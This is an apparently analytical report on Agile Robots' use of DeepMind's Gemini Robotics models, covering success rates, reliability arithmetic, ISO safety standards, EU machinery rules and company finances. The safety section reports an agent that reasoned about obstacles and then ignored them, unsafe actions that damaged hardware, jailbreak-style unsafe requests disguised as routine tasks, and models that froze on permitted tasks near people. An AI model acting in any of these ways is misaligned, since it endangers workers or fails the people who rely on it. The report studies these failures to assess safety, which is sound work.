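The Franka Duo results are the most relevant to Agile Robots, which owns Franka, and precise insertion is the task closest to the connector job. The 89.6% for that task is only a little below the 92.8% that the Stuttgart group's small network averaged over five connectors. That network could only insert connectors, whereas DeepMind used the same VLA, with the same weights, for every row of the table. This is real progress, because general models had until then looked much less precise than specialised ones.

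How close the two results are depends on what the Franka arms were inserting. A peg with a millimetre of play is far easier to insert than a connector with 0.2 millimetres, and the summary doesn't give the objects or the play. The number of attempts also matters. If 89.6% is a plain share of attempts, there were at least 48 attempts. With 43 successes in 48 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 78% and 95%.

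The arms did worse at general picking and placing than at insertion, although insertion sounds harder. This is probably because the general test used a wider range of objects and instructions, while the insertion test repeated a few known tasks. A factory job is more like the insertion test in this respect, since an engineer knows in advance which parts will arrive.

Apollo 2 did much worse at picking objects up from the floor than from a shelf or table. To reach the floor, the robot has to crouch and lean forward while keeping its balance, and its head cameras are further from the object. Agile Robots' humanoid, Agile ONE, would face the same difficulty picking up anything that falls.

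### Why grippers did better than hands

The same weights controlled all these robots, so the gap between grippers and hands isn't due to a better model for the Franka arms. Much of it probably comes from the number of movements the model has to get right. A two-fingered gripper has one degree of freedom, so to hold a plug the model only has to output how far to close it. The SharpaWave hand has 22 degrees of freedom, and the model has to coordinate up to that many to hold the same plug. If one finger arrives early, it can push the plug out of place before the others touch it.

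A gripper also holds things more predictably than a five-fingered hand. Its two flat fingers press on opposite sides of the plug, which usually keeps it at the same angle. A plug held between five rounded fingertips can turn by a few degrees, and the model has to detect and correct this even though the fingers may be hiding the plug from the camera.

Training data could also explain some of the difference. Most of the demonstrations DeepMind recorded for the first Gemini Robotics models came from robots with grippers. Gripper demonstrations are easier to record because an operator can control a gripper completely by squeezing a handle, while it is awkward to steer five fingers without feeling what they touch.

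The robot's success rate was 92% at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in. Screwing a bulb in is harder because the robot has to line up the thread and keep the bulb straight while its fingers let go and take a new grip, whereas a bulb being unscrewed is already threaded and only has to be turned. All five results for the SharpaWave hand are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with DeepMind making 25 attempts at each task. Even with so few attempts, a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance.

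The comparison exaggerates the gripper's advantage. DeepMind gave the hands tasks that need fingers, such as tying a bag, and didn't publish results for a gripper on the same tasks. The Franka arms also had a fixed base, while the hands were on a humanoid. Still, the results strengthen the case for using a simple gripper to insert connectors. They also suggest that the model isn't yet reliable enough for most jobs that would justify Agile Robots' five-fingered hand.

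### Version 2.5 and the Mercedes-Benz trial

Google DeepMind calls Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November, its most capable VLA. It tested the model in the laboratory on more than 200 real-world tasks, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The tasks included serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates were 30 to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster.

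These are relative increases, so they don't show how often the robots succeeded. A rate that doubled could have gone from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. A rate that rose by 30% can't have started above 77%, and precise insertion was already at 89.6% in July. The tests must therefore have left it out, grouped it with weaker tasks or used a different baseline. The range gives little idea of how much version 2.5 improves on jobs the earlier model already did well.

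The trial with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz is more informative for industry. It took place on working car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 did kitting, which meant taking metal brackets from bins of loose parts and putting them into containers in the order the line needed them. Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026), a Slovenian magazine report, also describes robots placing the brackets in trays in sequence. The ER model tracked the whole job, and version 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

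Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few more weeks of training had improved the model's performance considerably, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. 宋 (2026) reports these remarks in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* without figures for either change. Even a small drop can matter when success rates are high. If the robot had succeeded 98% of the time before the move, a fall to 96% would have doubled its failures.

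The further training probably explains much of the difference from July, when the Franka arms scored 78.9% on kits of various tools. Apollo 2 had weeks of preparation for one job with one kind of part. If Agile Robots' customers need similar preparation, learned control would be better suited to a job that runs for years than to a batch of 200 cables.

DeepMind has not disclosed the number of attempts, the length of the task or the pace of the line, and the press reports don't mention how often people had to step in. The 96% success rate is hard to interpret without these details. For example, if the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 80 to 99%. If it succeeded in 480 of 500, the plausible range would be 94 to 97%.

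It is also unclear what counted as one attempt. If 96% is the success rate for a single bracket, only about 66% of ten-bracket containers would be completely right. If it is the rate for a full container of ten, the robot placed each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time.

Whichever it was, the trial has limited relevance to inserting connectors, because a bracket can land several millimetres from the middle of its compartment without causing trouble. The trial does show that an ER model and a VLA together can do useful work with real parts in a car plant, which DeepMind had not shown when Agile Robots signed up in March.

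### Who can use the models

Any developer can use ER 2 through Google's API or its AI Studio website, and some business customers also have access through a private preview. Google gave version 2 of the VLA to early-access partners and On-Device 2 to trusted testers. Version 2.5 is available to Google's robotics partners, which presumably include Agile Robots.

A factory can therefore try ER 2 without a partner but needs one to get a VLA. As long as that restriction lasts, Agile Robots, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics can offer customers something they can't order directly from Google.

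Google DeepMind requires public users of ER 2 to exercise discretion before using it in production, and bars safety-critical uses where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The ban probably doesn't cover choosing which cable to pick up, but it would cover deciding whether an arm may move while someone is reaching into its workspace. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also warns people who apply to test the models that the company hasn't tried them on every make of robot.

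### What 96% would mean in production

At a 96% success rate, about 19 of the 480 attempts in a shift fail, or one every 25 minutes. Failures affect a larger share of products when each product needs several steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. For ten steps at 96%, this is 0.96^10, or about 66%, so about a third of the products would need attention.

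Proving that a robot is reliable enough is a separate difficulty. Suppose a customer will accept no more than one failure in 1,000 attempts. A robot that fails exactly that often has a probability of 0.999^n of getting through n attempts without a failure. To be 95% confident that the real robot is better than this, engineers need an n that makes such a lucky run less than 5% likely:

0.999^n < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

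If one attempt does fail, the number needed rises to about 4,750. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

| Success rate per step | Failures per shift | Ten steps in a row | Faultless attempts needed to show it | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 35% | 29 | Half an hour |
| 96% | 19 | 66% | 74 | 1¼ hours |
| 99% | 5 | 90% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 99.9% | One every two shifts | 99% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
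| 99.99% | One every 21 shifts | 99.9% | 29,956 | 500 hours |

A robot with a true success rate of 96% has less than a 2% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. None of the results DeepMind has published for versions 2 and 2.5 comes close to showing a 99.9% success rate, and a test of 25 or 50 attempts couldn't show it even if the robot never failed.

The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which is optimistic. Factory failures tend to cluster, because a dirty lens or a bad batch of plugs affects hundreds of cycles. Three thousand successful attempts in one week on one batch are weaker evidence than the same number spread over several months.

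Even so, a plant may not need a 99.9% success rate for every job. If clearing a failure takes a minute, a robot that succeeds 96% of the time needs about 19 minutes of someone's time per shift. One person could look after ten such robots and still have more than half the shift free. For kitting, where a missing bracket is easy to spot and costs little to replace, this could already be worthwhile if the robots are cheap and fast enough. It would not be worthwhile at a station where each failure stops the whole line.

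### How much a second attempt helps

The usual reply to this arithmetic is that robots, like people, can notice a mistake and try again. ER 2's progress tracking is meant for this, and Hansen and Xu say a robot can use it to retry a failed step without restarting the whole job. DeepMind's longer tasks depend on retrying, which works only because most wrong decisions can be reversed. Parada describes jobs of several minutes that involve hundreds of decisions. If a job required 200 correct decisions and the robot got each one right 99% of the time, it would finish only 13% of such jobs without retries.

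If p is the success rate of one attempt, d is the share of failures that the robot detects and r is the success rate of the second attempt, the overall success rate is:

p + (1 − p) × d × r

If p is 96%, detection is perfect and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, this comes to 99.84%, which cuts failures from 19 per shift to fewer than one. The robot's movements don't have to become more accurate to achieve this, which makes recovery a better route to factory reliability than trying to get every first attempt right.

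Both assumptions are generous, though. If the robot detects only 90% of its failures, the overall rate falls to 99.5%, which leaves between two and three failures per shift. About two of these go unnoticed, and allowing more attempts won't fix them, because the robot only tries again when it detects a failure. Unnoticed failures are also the worst kind. A worker can deal with a robot that has stopped and signaled for help, but without an electrical test, a loose plug behind a door panel may go undetected until the customer's window stops working.

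The second attempt may also be harder than the first. A bracket that the robot couldn't grasp may be wedged under another one, and it will still be wedged when the robot tries again. If second attempts succeed only half the time, perfect detection raises the overall success rate to just 98%, which leaves nearly ten failures per shift. Some mistakes, such as bending a pin, don't allow a second attempt at all. When a part fell on the floor, Apollo 2 failed to recover it more than half the time in July.

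The 96% success rate from the Mercedes-Benz plants may already include retries, because the ER model was supervising the job. If so, the figure already reflects much of the gain from recovery, and the remaining 4% are failures the robot couldn't detect or correct. If the figure counts only first attempts, the success rate after retries could be much higher.

Retrying takes time as well. If 4% of cycles take twice as long, the average rises from 60 to 62.4 seconds, a small loss for a robot that fills containers ahead of the line and can build up a few spares. A robot plugging cables into doors on a moving conveyor can't build up spares, and if its first attempt fails, the door may be out of reach before it can finish the second. Agile Robots could leave a gap in the schedule, stop each door at the station until the plug is in, or have a person at the next station finish the job. With a model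 that is right 90 to 96% of the time, station design, which is Krause's speciality, may determine whether the robot is worth buying.

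## Keeping workers safe around robots run by a learned model

The station has to protect people even when the model is wrong. If the robot misses a socket while inserting a plug, the error usually wastes a minute of someone's time, but it can break a finger if a worker's hand is in front of the socket.

A robot arm can hurt people by hitting them or crushing a hand against the door. A robot can also hurt people by carrying out an instruction that is dangerous in its setting. For example, plugging in the grey cable might power the window motor while a colleague on the far side of the door has their fingers in the window frame. The window would close on their fingers even if the arm moved slowly and gently. Google DeepMind uses the term semantic safety for protection against dangers like this, which depend on what objects and instructions mean.

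Manufacturers have decades of experience preventing contact injuries, and most of their methods work the same way whether a program or a neural network determines the robot's movements.

### Stops, zones and limits on force

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. The 2025 edition of Part 2 incorporates rules for working close to people that ISO had published separately in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066. It also applies the word "collaborative" to applications rather than robots, since even a light, compliant arm is dangerous when it holds a blade.

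For the connector job, an engineer could choose from several protective measures:

- A fence or light curtain surrounds the arm, and the controller stops the motors when someone opens the gate or breaks the beam.
- A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. The arm slows down as the person approaches and stops if they come too close. The standard calls this speed and separation monitoring.
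- The arm may touch people, but the controller limits its speed and force so that contact doesn't injure them.
- Limits on each joint keep the arm out of places it never needs to reach, such as the aisle behind it.

ISO/TS 15066 sets the force limit for a trapped hand at 140 newtons. An impedance-controlled arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre reaches that force only if its target is 28 centimetres beyond the hand. At 50,000 newtons per metre, 2.8 millimetres is enough. A wrong setting could make a compliant arm stiff, so a separate certified function has to monitor or limit the force.

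For speed and separation monitoring, the engineer calculates how far the person and the robot can travel before the robot stands still:

S = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + C

Here v_p and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the system's reaction time, t_s is the robot's stopping time, and b is its braking distance. C is a margin for measurement errors and for an outstretched hand that the scanner hasn't detected. Engineers normally assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. For a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, with a system that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes that take another 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop it, the distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres, plus the margin.

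### Why the stop sits outside the learned model

An extra second of reaction time would add 2.6 metres to that distance, because the person would walk another 1.6 metres and the robot would move another metre. The station would then need about three and a half metres of clear floor on every side people can approach from. An error of one second is realistic for a model that interprets video, given that ER 2 was off by an average of 0.96 seconds when DeepMind tested how well it timed events.

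Reliability is a harder problem than speed. Safety functions on industrial robots commonly must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers achieve this by building two independent circuits from components with known failure rates. The circuits check each other, and if one fails, the other stops the robot.

Nobody can analyse a large neural network in that way, so engineers have to test it instead. To be 95% confident that a model has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours, they would need about 3 million hours without one. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or almost three and a half years for 100 robots. Strictly speaking, they would have to start again after each retraining, so this kind of proof is incompatible with a data flywheel.

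A model's written reasoning is not a substitute for a test. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* presents this reasoning as a way to make a robot's decisions easier to follow. But *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes an agent that reasoned explicitly about obstacles and then produced plans that ignored them. In another evaluation the survey covers, researchers let a leading model directly control a robot's end effector and had to halt the tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

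Engineers can also write safety rules into a model's instructions. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) turned measures from ISO 10218-2:2025 into five rules for a language model that directs a humanoid. One rule, with thresholds chosen for the study, capped the robot's speed at 30% if a person was less than a metre away. Others told the model to stop if the camera failed and to shut down if the battery ran low. The speed cap resembles speed and separation monitoring, but the study's depth camera was not safety-rated. A certified system measures the distance with a safety-rated sensor and does not rely on a language model to recall the rule.

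Google DeepMind describes the way Gemini Robotics stops for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". For On-Device 2, it recommends three layers of safety: an embodied reasoning model for semantic safety, low-level controllers that avoid collisions and control force and balance, and hardware-specific safety mechanisms beneath them.

Success rates are therefore a poor measure of safety. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, an essay by a company founder with forty years' experience of industrial control systems, argues that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace qualify a system by what it does when it fails. By that standard, a factory can use a picking robot that succeeds 97% of the time and never crushes a hand, but not one that succeeds 99.9% of the time and occasionally does something irreversible. Certified outer layers could put a Gemini model in the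 first category because they limit the harm from a wrong movement, even though they don't correct the model's mistakes.

Cutting the power works best for an arm bolted to the floor, which stands still, whereas a walking humanoid falls over. If Agile ONE's centre of gravity dropped by 75 centimetres, its 69 kilograms would release about 500 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram weight falling 10 metres. The robot has to keep its motors running to stop safely, so its balance controller becomes part of the safety system. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. Until engineers have an accepted way to certify a stop with the motors running, the safest option is to keep people away from a walking robot, but that removes much of the reason for giving it a human shape.

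### How DeepMind tests for dangerous instructions

DeepMind compares its layered approach to safety to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. The comparison assumes that the layers fail for different reasons. If an ER model and a VLA rely on the same camera and a door blocks its view of a worker, both may miss the worker. A laser scanner mounted elsewhere therefore adds more protection than a second model that uses the same camera.

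For the semantic layer, DeepMind has built a series of tests named after Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original ASIMOV benchmark, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based partly on hospital injury reports. The best-scoring model, which was given a written set of rules, matched the desired answers 84.3% of the time.

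Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, added video and the limits of particular robot bodies, such as how much force an arm may use. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, every leading model tested broke at least 30% of these constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced. Still, with failure rates this high, the robot's controller should enforce force limits instead of relying on the model to follow them.

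DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 to test how an ER model behaves while directing a robot. According to Parada, it measures the model's ability to refuse unsafe tool calls, predict whether a task is possible, and ask for human help when uncertain. In the car door example, the ER model would have to detect the fingers in the window frame and withhold the call that tells the VLA to insert the plug. If the frame was out of view, the ER model should ask someone to check.

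This is a better test for factory use than questions about pictures, because it examines what the model does rather than what it knows. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that agents which reliably approved valid actions when given all the evidence did much worse when they had to gather the evidence and act themselves. *ARC* describes ASIMOV-Agentic as necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model under set conditions and doesn't determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site. A plant would have to settle that in its own risk assessment.

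ER 2 also scored higher than ER 1.6 and other leading models on following safety instructions and detecting people nearby, according to Hansen and Xu. In DeepMind's tests, it stopped a humanoid when a person was close and restarted it automatically once the area was clear. The restart needs more caution than the stop. An unnecessary stop wastes only a few seconds, but restarting is dangerous if the person has just moved behind a door, so a safety-rated scanner should be able to block the restart. A plant also can't work out how often ER 2 misses someone from its high ranking among models.

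Google DeepMind reported that version 2.5 raised the rate at which robots finished a task safely by 33% around obstacles and 43% near people. If the 43% is a relative increase, the earlier model finished safely in at most 70% of attempts near people, because a higher rate would now exceed 100%. If it means percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 57%. Either way, at least three in ten of the earlier model's attempts near people ended unsafely or unfinished. The improvement could be very large in practice, but it could still leave the new model far below what a safety engineer would accept as the only protection.

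DeepMind released another benchmark with version 2.5, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which measures whether robots resist unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. The company also reported 99.5% resistance to such requests for Gemini 4 Argon, up from 82% for ER 2. But Argon is a general model that DeepMind used for simulation during development. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) also notes that the company didn't identify the 99.5% as a score on the new benchmark. The figure therefore doesn't show how safe version 2.5 is in a factory.

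### Whether the outer layers are enough

A factory arguably needs only the certified outer layers. An engineer knows in advance which parts arrive at the connector station and which instructions the robot can receive. If plugging in the cable could start the window motor, the plant can leave the door's power supply off until the work is finished. That is cheaper and more dependable than using an ER model to look for fingers. If someone anticipates them, many semantic dangers at a fixed station can be handled with ordinary engineering like this.

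The safety case gets weaker as the robot becomes more general. A risk assessment under ISO 10218 covers the workpiece as well as the arm. A force of 140 newtons is more dangerous through the tip of a screwdriver than through a flat plastic housing, but a force monitor can't detect the difference. A programmed arm picks up only the plug, while a VLA that can follow the instruction "pick up the screwdriver" might also pick it up by mistake, so the engineer has to assess everything within reach or keep the bench clear.

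*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) raises a related objection to guardrails, which are programs that monitor a robot's actions and block those that break a rule. Guardrails handle explicit hazards well, but they abort the task, and they work poorly when the instruction is harmless and the danger comes from a change in the scene. The paper is about robots in homes, where such changes are much more common than at a station in a car plant. But a humanoid that carries parts through the plant would face conditions closer to those in a home, such as spills, open drawers and people kneeling behind a car.

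Certified layers can also slow a robot down. If people walk past the connector station 60 times an hour and the arm pauses for five seconds each time, it loses about 8% of its working time. A fence avoids the pauses, but a worker can't easily help with a difficult cable. Without a fence, the arm may always have to move slowly to stay within the contact limits.

An ER model could reduce the pauses without safety depending on it. If it detected someone heading for the station, it could slow the arm or send it to work on the far side of the door, and the person might never enter the zone that triggers the stop. If it missed the person, the scanner would still stop the arm, so the mistake would cause only a delay.

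Relying on models for caution has its own drawback. *LEASH* (2026) tested general AI models that controlled robots. On a real robot, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never safely succeeded at moving a cleaver around a person's hand or handing someone a small knife. In many attempts, the robot never began the required movement. The two GPT-6 models had rarely declined such tasks in simulation, so simulated tests can be misleading about how a model behaves around real people. The knife tasks are harsher than most factory work, and refusing them is arguably sensible, but a robot that freezes whenever a worker approaches would be of little use on an assembly line.

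*LEASH* also points out that long VLA skills make a robot faster but harder to supervise. An ER model that sends the whole instruction "insert the plug" has fewer natural points to intervene than one that approves the approach, the alignment and the push separately.

The outer layers are probably enough for a fixed arm with known parts, where semantic checks are mainly a useful extra, but a robot that moves around and accepts spoken instructions also needs the semantic checks. Nobody can yet certify the semantic layer to anything like the same level as the outer layers, so a plant has to compensate by restricting which tools the robot can reach, what it may do and who may instruct it.

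### What the EU will require from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. Like the directive, it requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, show that it meets the safety requirements and put the CE mark on it before sale. For a complete connector station, the manufacturer would normally be the company that puts the arm, gripper and safety equipment together, which could be Agile Robots' subsidiary Krause.

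The regulation also has requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer has to consider foreseeable hazards that could arise as the behaviour changes over the machine's life. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Software-based safety systems have to record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer has to make sure the machine keeps these records for a year. A connection to a remote device must not create a hazard, so if a VLA runs in a data centre, the arm has to remain safe when a command arrives late or not at all.

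The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether a Gemini VLA qualifies. DeepMind trains the model in advance, and its weights don't change while the robot works, so a narrow reading that covers only machines that learn while they work would exclude it. A broader reading would include a robot whose model is regularly updated using the robot's own recordings, as planned for the data flywheel. A cautious manufacturer would plan for the broader reading.

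The regulation requires an independent body to take part in the conformity assessment if the learned system performs a safety function. This requirement doesn't apply if the VLA only moves the arm while conventional, certified functions protect people. Manufacturers therefore have a strong commercial reason, as well as technical ones, to keep the model out of the safety system.

Under the regulation, retraining after delivery requires a new assessment only if it is a "substantial modification". Such a modification can be purely digital. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk and make further protective measures necessary, such as a new guard that involves changing the safety controls. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part of the machine.

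| Change after delivery | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| The VLA receives an update for the same plugs, within the same certified limits | No new conformity assessment, if the manufacturer planned for updates |
| The VLA learns to handle sharp parts, and the station needs a new guard linked to the safety controls | Substantial modification, unless the manufacturer had planned for it |
| An update changes a learned model that decides when to stop for people | The independent body may have to approve the change first |

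A manufacturer can therefore allow for later model updates by describing the planned ones in the original risk assessment and fixing limits on speed, force and space that no update may change. A description as broad as "any task the model may later learn" would not be useful. A factory that uses its own demonstrations to teach the robot an unplanned job could unknowingly become responsible for the result.

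The EU's AI Act adds duties such as documentation and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act counts AI that serves as a safety component of a machine as high-risk if the machine needs an independent assessment, and it applies these duties from August 2027. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone that date to August 2028 and to regulate AI in machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers don't face overlapping requirements. These rules probably have little practical effect on a station that keeps its safety functions outside the model.

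### What Agile Robots has disclosed

Agile Robots has said little publicly about how it would protect people from a robot running a Gemini model. Its arms have some of the necessary parts, such as joint torque sensors and collision detection, but a sensor can detect contact well without being part of a certified safety function. Franka's FR3, one of the arms DeepMind has adapted its models to, was still going through safety certification in July 2026.

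The most specific information comes from Ciupek, who names Agile Robots among the companies integrating Nvidia's Halos into their safety architectures. Halos is a safety system for robots and vehicles that combines computing hardware, software and testing services, and Nvidia first offered it to makers of self-driving cars. Ciupek also names the robot makers Agility and Dexory, the safety company FORT Robotics and the forklift maker KION. Ciupek links this work to warehouse robots, so Agile Robots may be using Halos for its transport vehicles before its robot arms.

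Halos could be relevant to the connector station too. SICK, a German maker of industrial sensors, is evaluating whether Halos can help industrial robots respond to changing conditions outside fixed zones. A scanner with fixed zones stops the arm for anyone who crosses a line, even someone walking away from the arm. A system that tracked the person's direction could avoid many of these stops. But it would have to interpret the scene, which engineers find hard to certify. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, is working with Accenture and Reynolds & Moore to speed up certification for industrial AI of this kind.

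Using Nvidia's Halos safety system around DeepMind's model creates no technical conflict. The safety system has to work whatever the model does, so a different company can supply it, and an independent design is less likely to fail in the same situations as the model. But integrating Halos doesn't certify a robot. Agile Robots would still have to show that the complete station, including its gripper, parts and people, meets the requirements.

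## What Agile Robots has built, sold and financed since the announcement

In the eight months after the announcement, Agile Robots started series production of its Agile ONE humanoid, presented a smaller humanoid developed with Nvidia, and raised $500 million. It doesn't appear to have shown a Gemini model running on any machine it sells under its own name.

### Humanoid production in Fürstenfeldbruck

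Agile Robots opened a factory in Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich, in early 2026. The plant has room to build up to 10,000 humanoids a year, according to *Milliardenbewertung*, a report from the German news agency dpa published in Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

Actual output is much harder to establish because Agile Robots doesn't seem to have published a count of finished humanoids. In November the company expected to produce around 2,000 units in 2026 and perhaps two or three times as many in 2027, Stanciuc reports. Over about 220 working days, 2,000 robots would be nine a day, which is a lot for a machine that the company first presented in November 2025. Koetsier (2026), in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*, mentions that the company aims to ship thousands of units in 2026, though this might include robot arms.

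Chen had given a different forecast three weeks earlier. Reuters' *Germany’s Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia* (2026) quotes him as expecting to make 1,000 to 2,000 of two smaller research models in 2027, with production starting by the end of 2026. The two forecasts are compatible only if nearly all of the 2,000 robots in 2026 are larger industrial ones and the company makes another 2,000 to 5,000 of those in 2027. That would take a lot of industrial customers, but Stanciuc names only Audi, which is testing Agile Robots' "latest systems". Those may not be humanoids.

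Robots do part of the assembly in Fürstenfeldbruck, but people still build the hands and put the finished machines together. So Agile Robots relies on people for much the same delicate work it hopes to automate for its customers. This may make economic sense, because at nine robots a day, and with a design that probably still changes often, an automated station for fitting fingers might never pay for itself.

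Agile Robots makes some humanoids with legs and others with wheels, but hasn't published how many of each. Ciupek reports that legs matter little in practice for now. Wheels seem more likely for the first factory jobs. When the company advertised for a student to teach a robot in a customer's plant, it called the robot a "semi-humanoid", which usually means a human-like upper body on a simpler base.

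### Prices, customers and revenue

Agile ONE has no list price. Agile Robots sells it in automation packages with arms, transport robots and software, and sets the price by project, according to DirectIndustry (2026). Brandes, who spoke for the company, acknowledged that a transport robot or an arm will sometimes be a better choice than Agile ONE.

This makes sense for a company that owns Krause, the production-line builder it bought in April. A customer with a difficult assembly job may not care which machine does it. But without a price for the humanoid, outsiders can't compare its cost with that of a worker or a pair of robot arms on a base.

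The company is also considering leasing robots to customers for busy seasons. A customer could then return a robot that fails too often, so Agile Robots would carry more of the risk of an unreliable model. The company would also need more capital, because it would pay for each robot upfront and recover the money over months or years.

The revenue figures leave limited room for sales of 2,000 humanoids in 2026. Sacra's *$339M/year Tesla Optimus-ification of European factories* estimates 2025 revenue at $339 million and gives the company's 2026 guidance as roughly $690 million, an increase of about $350 million. Part of that increase comes from Krause. If Krause's annual revenue is €200 million, the low end of thyssenkrupp's "hundreds of millions", nine months of it add €150 million, or about $167 million. Even if the rest of the business didn't grow, the remaining $184 million would come to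 only $92,000 for each of the 2,000 robots. If Krause's revenue is €300 million, the figure falls to about $50,000.

Those would be low prices for a large industrial humanoid with two five-fingered hands. It's more likely that Agile Robots didn't plan to sell all 2,000 in the same year. Some may go to its own training centres, some may be leased, and others may still be in stock at year-end. The calculation relies on Sacra's estimates and an assumed figure for Krause, so it can't rule out strong sales, but it suggests that 2026 production figures are a poor guide to how many humanoids customers have bought.

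In November 2026, Agile Robots reported "more than 20,000" installed solutions, the same figure as a year earlier, so either sales have slowed sharply or the company hasn't updated the number.

Its workforce figures have changed more. By November the company had over 3,500 employees, including more than 2,000 developers. That was about 500 more developers than in April, but only 300 more employees overall. Agile Robots may have replaced other staff with engineers, but a looser definition of "developer" or generous rounding could also explain the difference.

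### No published robot running Gemini

Neither company seems to have published any example of a Gemini Robotics model running on a Diana 7, Thor arm, Agile Hand or Agile ONE, whether in a demonstration, in a pilot or at a customer site. DeepMind has run its models on arms made by Agile Robots' subsidiary Franka, but it was already doing so before the partnership.

Agile Robots has shown its humanoid in public without Gemini being mentioned as the source of its skills. TPI Media Group reported that the robot opened a box and placed a tool inside in front of a crowd at an industrial trade fair in Germany in April 2026. A VLA could do this, but so could one of Agile Robots' own models or an operator with remote controls. It is also unclear whether the tests at Audi used Gemini, because Stanciuc doesn't name the AI model.

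Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, notes that the latest vision-language-action (VLA) model isn't available to the public, so outsiders, such as a university with an Agile Robots machine, can't just download and try it.

Eight months without news isn't strong evidence of failure. Apptronik announced its partnership with DeepMind in December 2024, and the results from Mercedes-Benz plants came out almost 23 months later. At that pace, Agile Robots would have its first factory results in early 2028. It might be faster, because DeepMind's models have improved and the Diana 7 resembles an arm they already control. A customer could also be keeping a current pilot confidential.

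Still, the lack of any demonstration is a little surprising, since one would have been useful publicity for both companies. If On-Device 2 needed no more examples for a pair of Diana 7 arms than it usually does for a new robot, they could have filmed a simple picking task within weeks. Perhaps they tried it and thought it too basic to publish, or perhaps they have put their effort into harder work.

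### The research humanoid built with Nvidia

On 21 October 2026, at Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin, Agile Robots and Nvidia presented the Agile ONE SN, a humanoid for research. It is 1.4 metres tall, compared with 1.74 metres for Agile ONE, and each arm can carry up to 3 kilograms. The smaller size makes it easier and safer for researchers to handle.

Reuters gives a weight of about 34 kilograms, while Gasgoo's *Agile Robots and NVIDIA Unveil Agile ONE SN Humanoid Robot for Research* (2026) gives 43. One outlet may have swapped the digits, or the lower figure may leave out the hands and some of the equipment. Stanciuc's "around 40kg" is closer to Gasgoo's figure.

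The robot has depth and wrist cameras, a laser scanner that maps its surroundings in three dimensions, and a balance sensor. It uses five-fingered hands from Wuji rather than Agile Robots' own, according to *Agile Robots raises $500M funding led by SoftBank at $8.5B valuation* (Dotson, 2026). Weight could be one reason, since an Agile Hand weighs 1.5 kilograms, half of what the SN's arm can carry. The SN's body has 31 degrees of freedom, probably not counting the fingers, because two hands like Agile Robots' own would alone have 32.

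The "N" in the name stands for Nvidia, which supplies the onboard computer, Jetson Thor, and the robot's software. The software includes GR00T 1.7, a VLA from Nvidia's GR00T family, and a controller for the whole body. A laboratory that wants to teach the robot to pick up a plug could use it roughly as follows:

1. An operator records demonstrations.
2. The software generates further training examples from them, with the plug in other places or under different lighting.
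3. The laboratory fine-tunes GR00T on both sets and tests the result in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's simulator, which comes with a digital model of the robot.
4. The trained model goes onto the Jetson computer, and the researchers test it on the real plug.

Researchers can already assemble a similar system from separate parts, but Spencer Huang, who manages Nvidia's robotics products, told Reuters that getting them to work together can take two or three months. The ready-made configuration is meant to save most of that time. A plainer version, the Agile ONE S, is for laboratories and developers who don't need the Nvidia configuration.

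Nobody seems to have received either model by early December. TechNode expects them to be available in early 2027, and Chen described Stanford University and ETH Zurich as potential customers. The plan for up to 2,000 units therefore depends on demand the company has not yet demonstrated.

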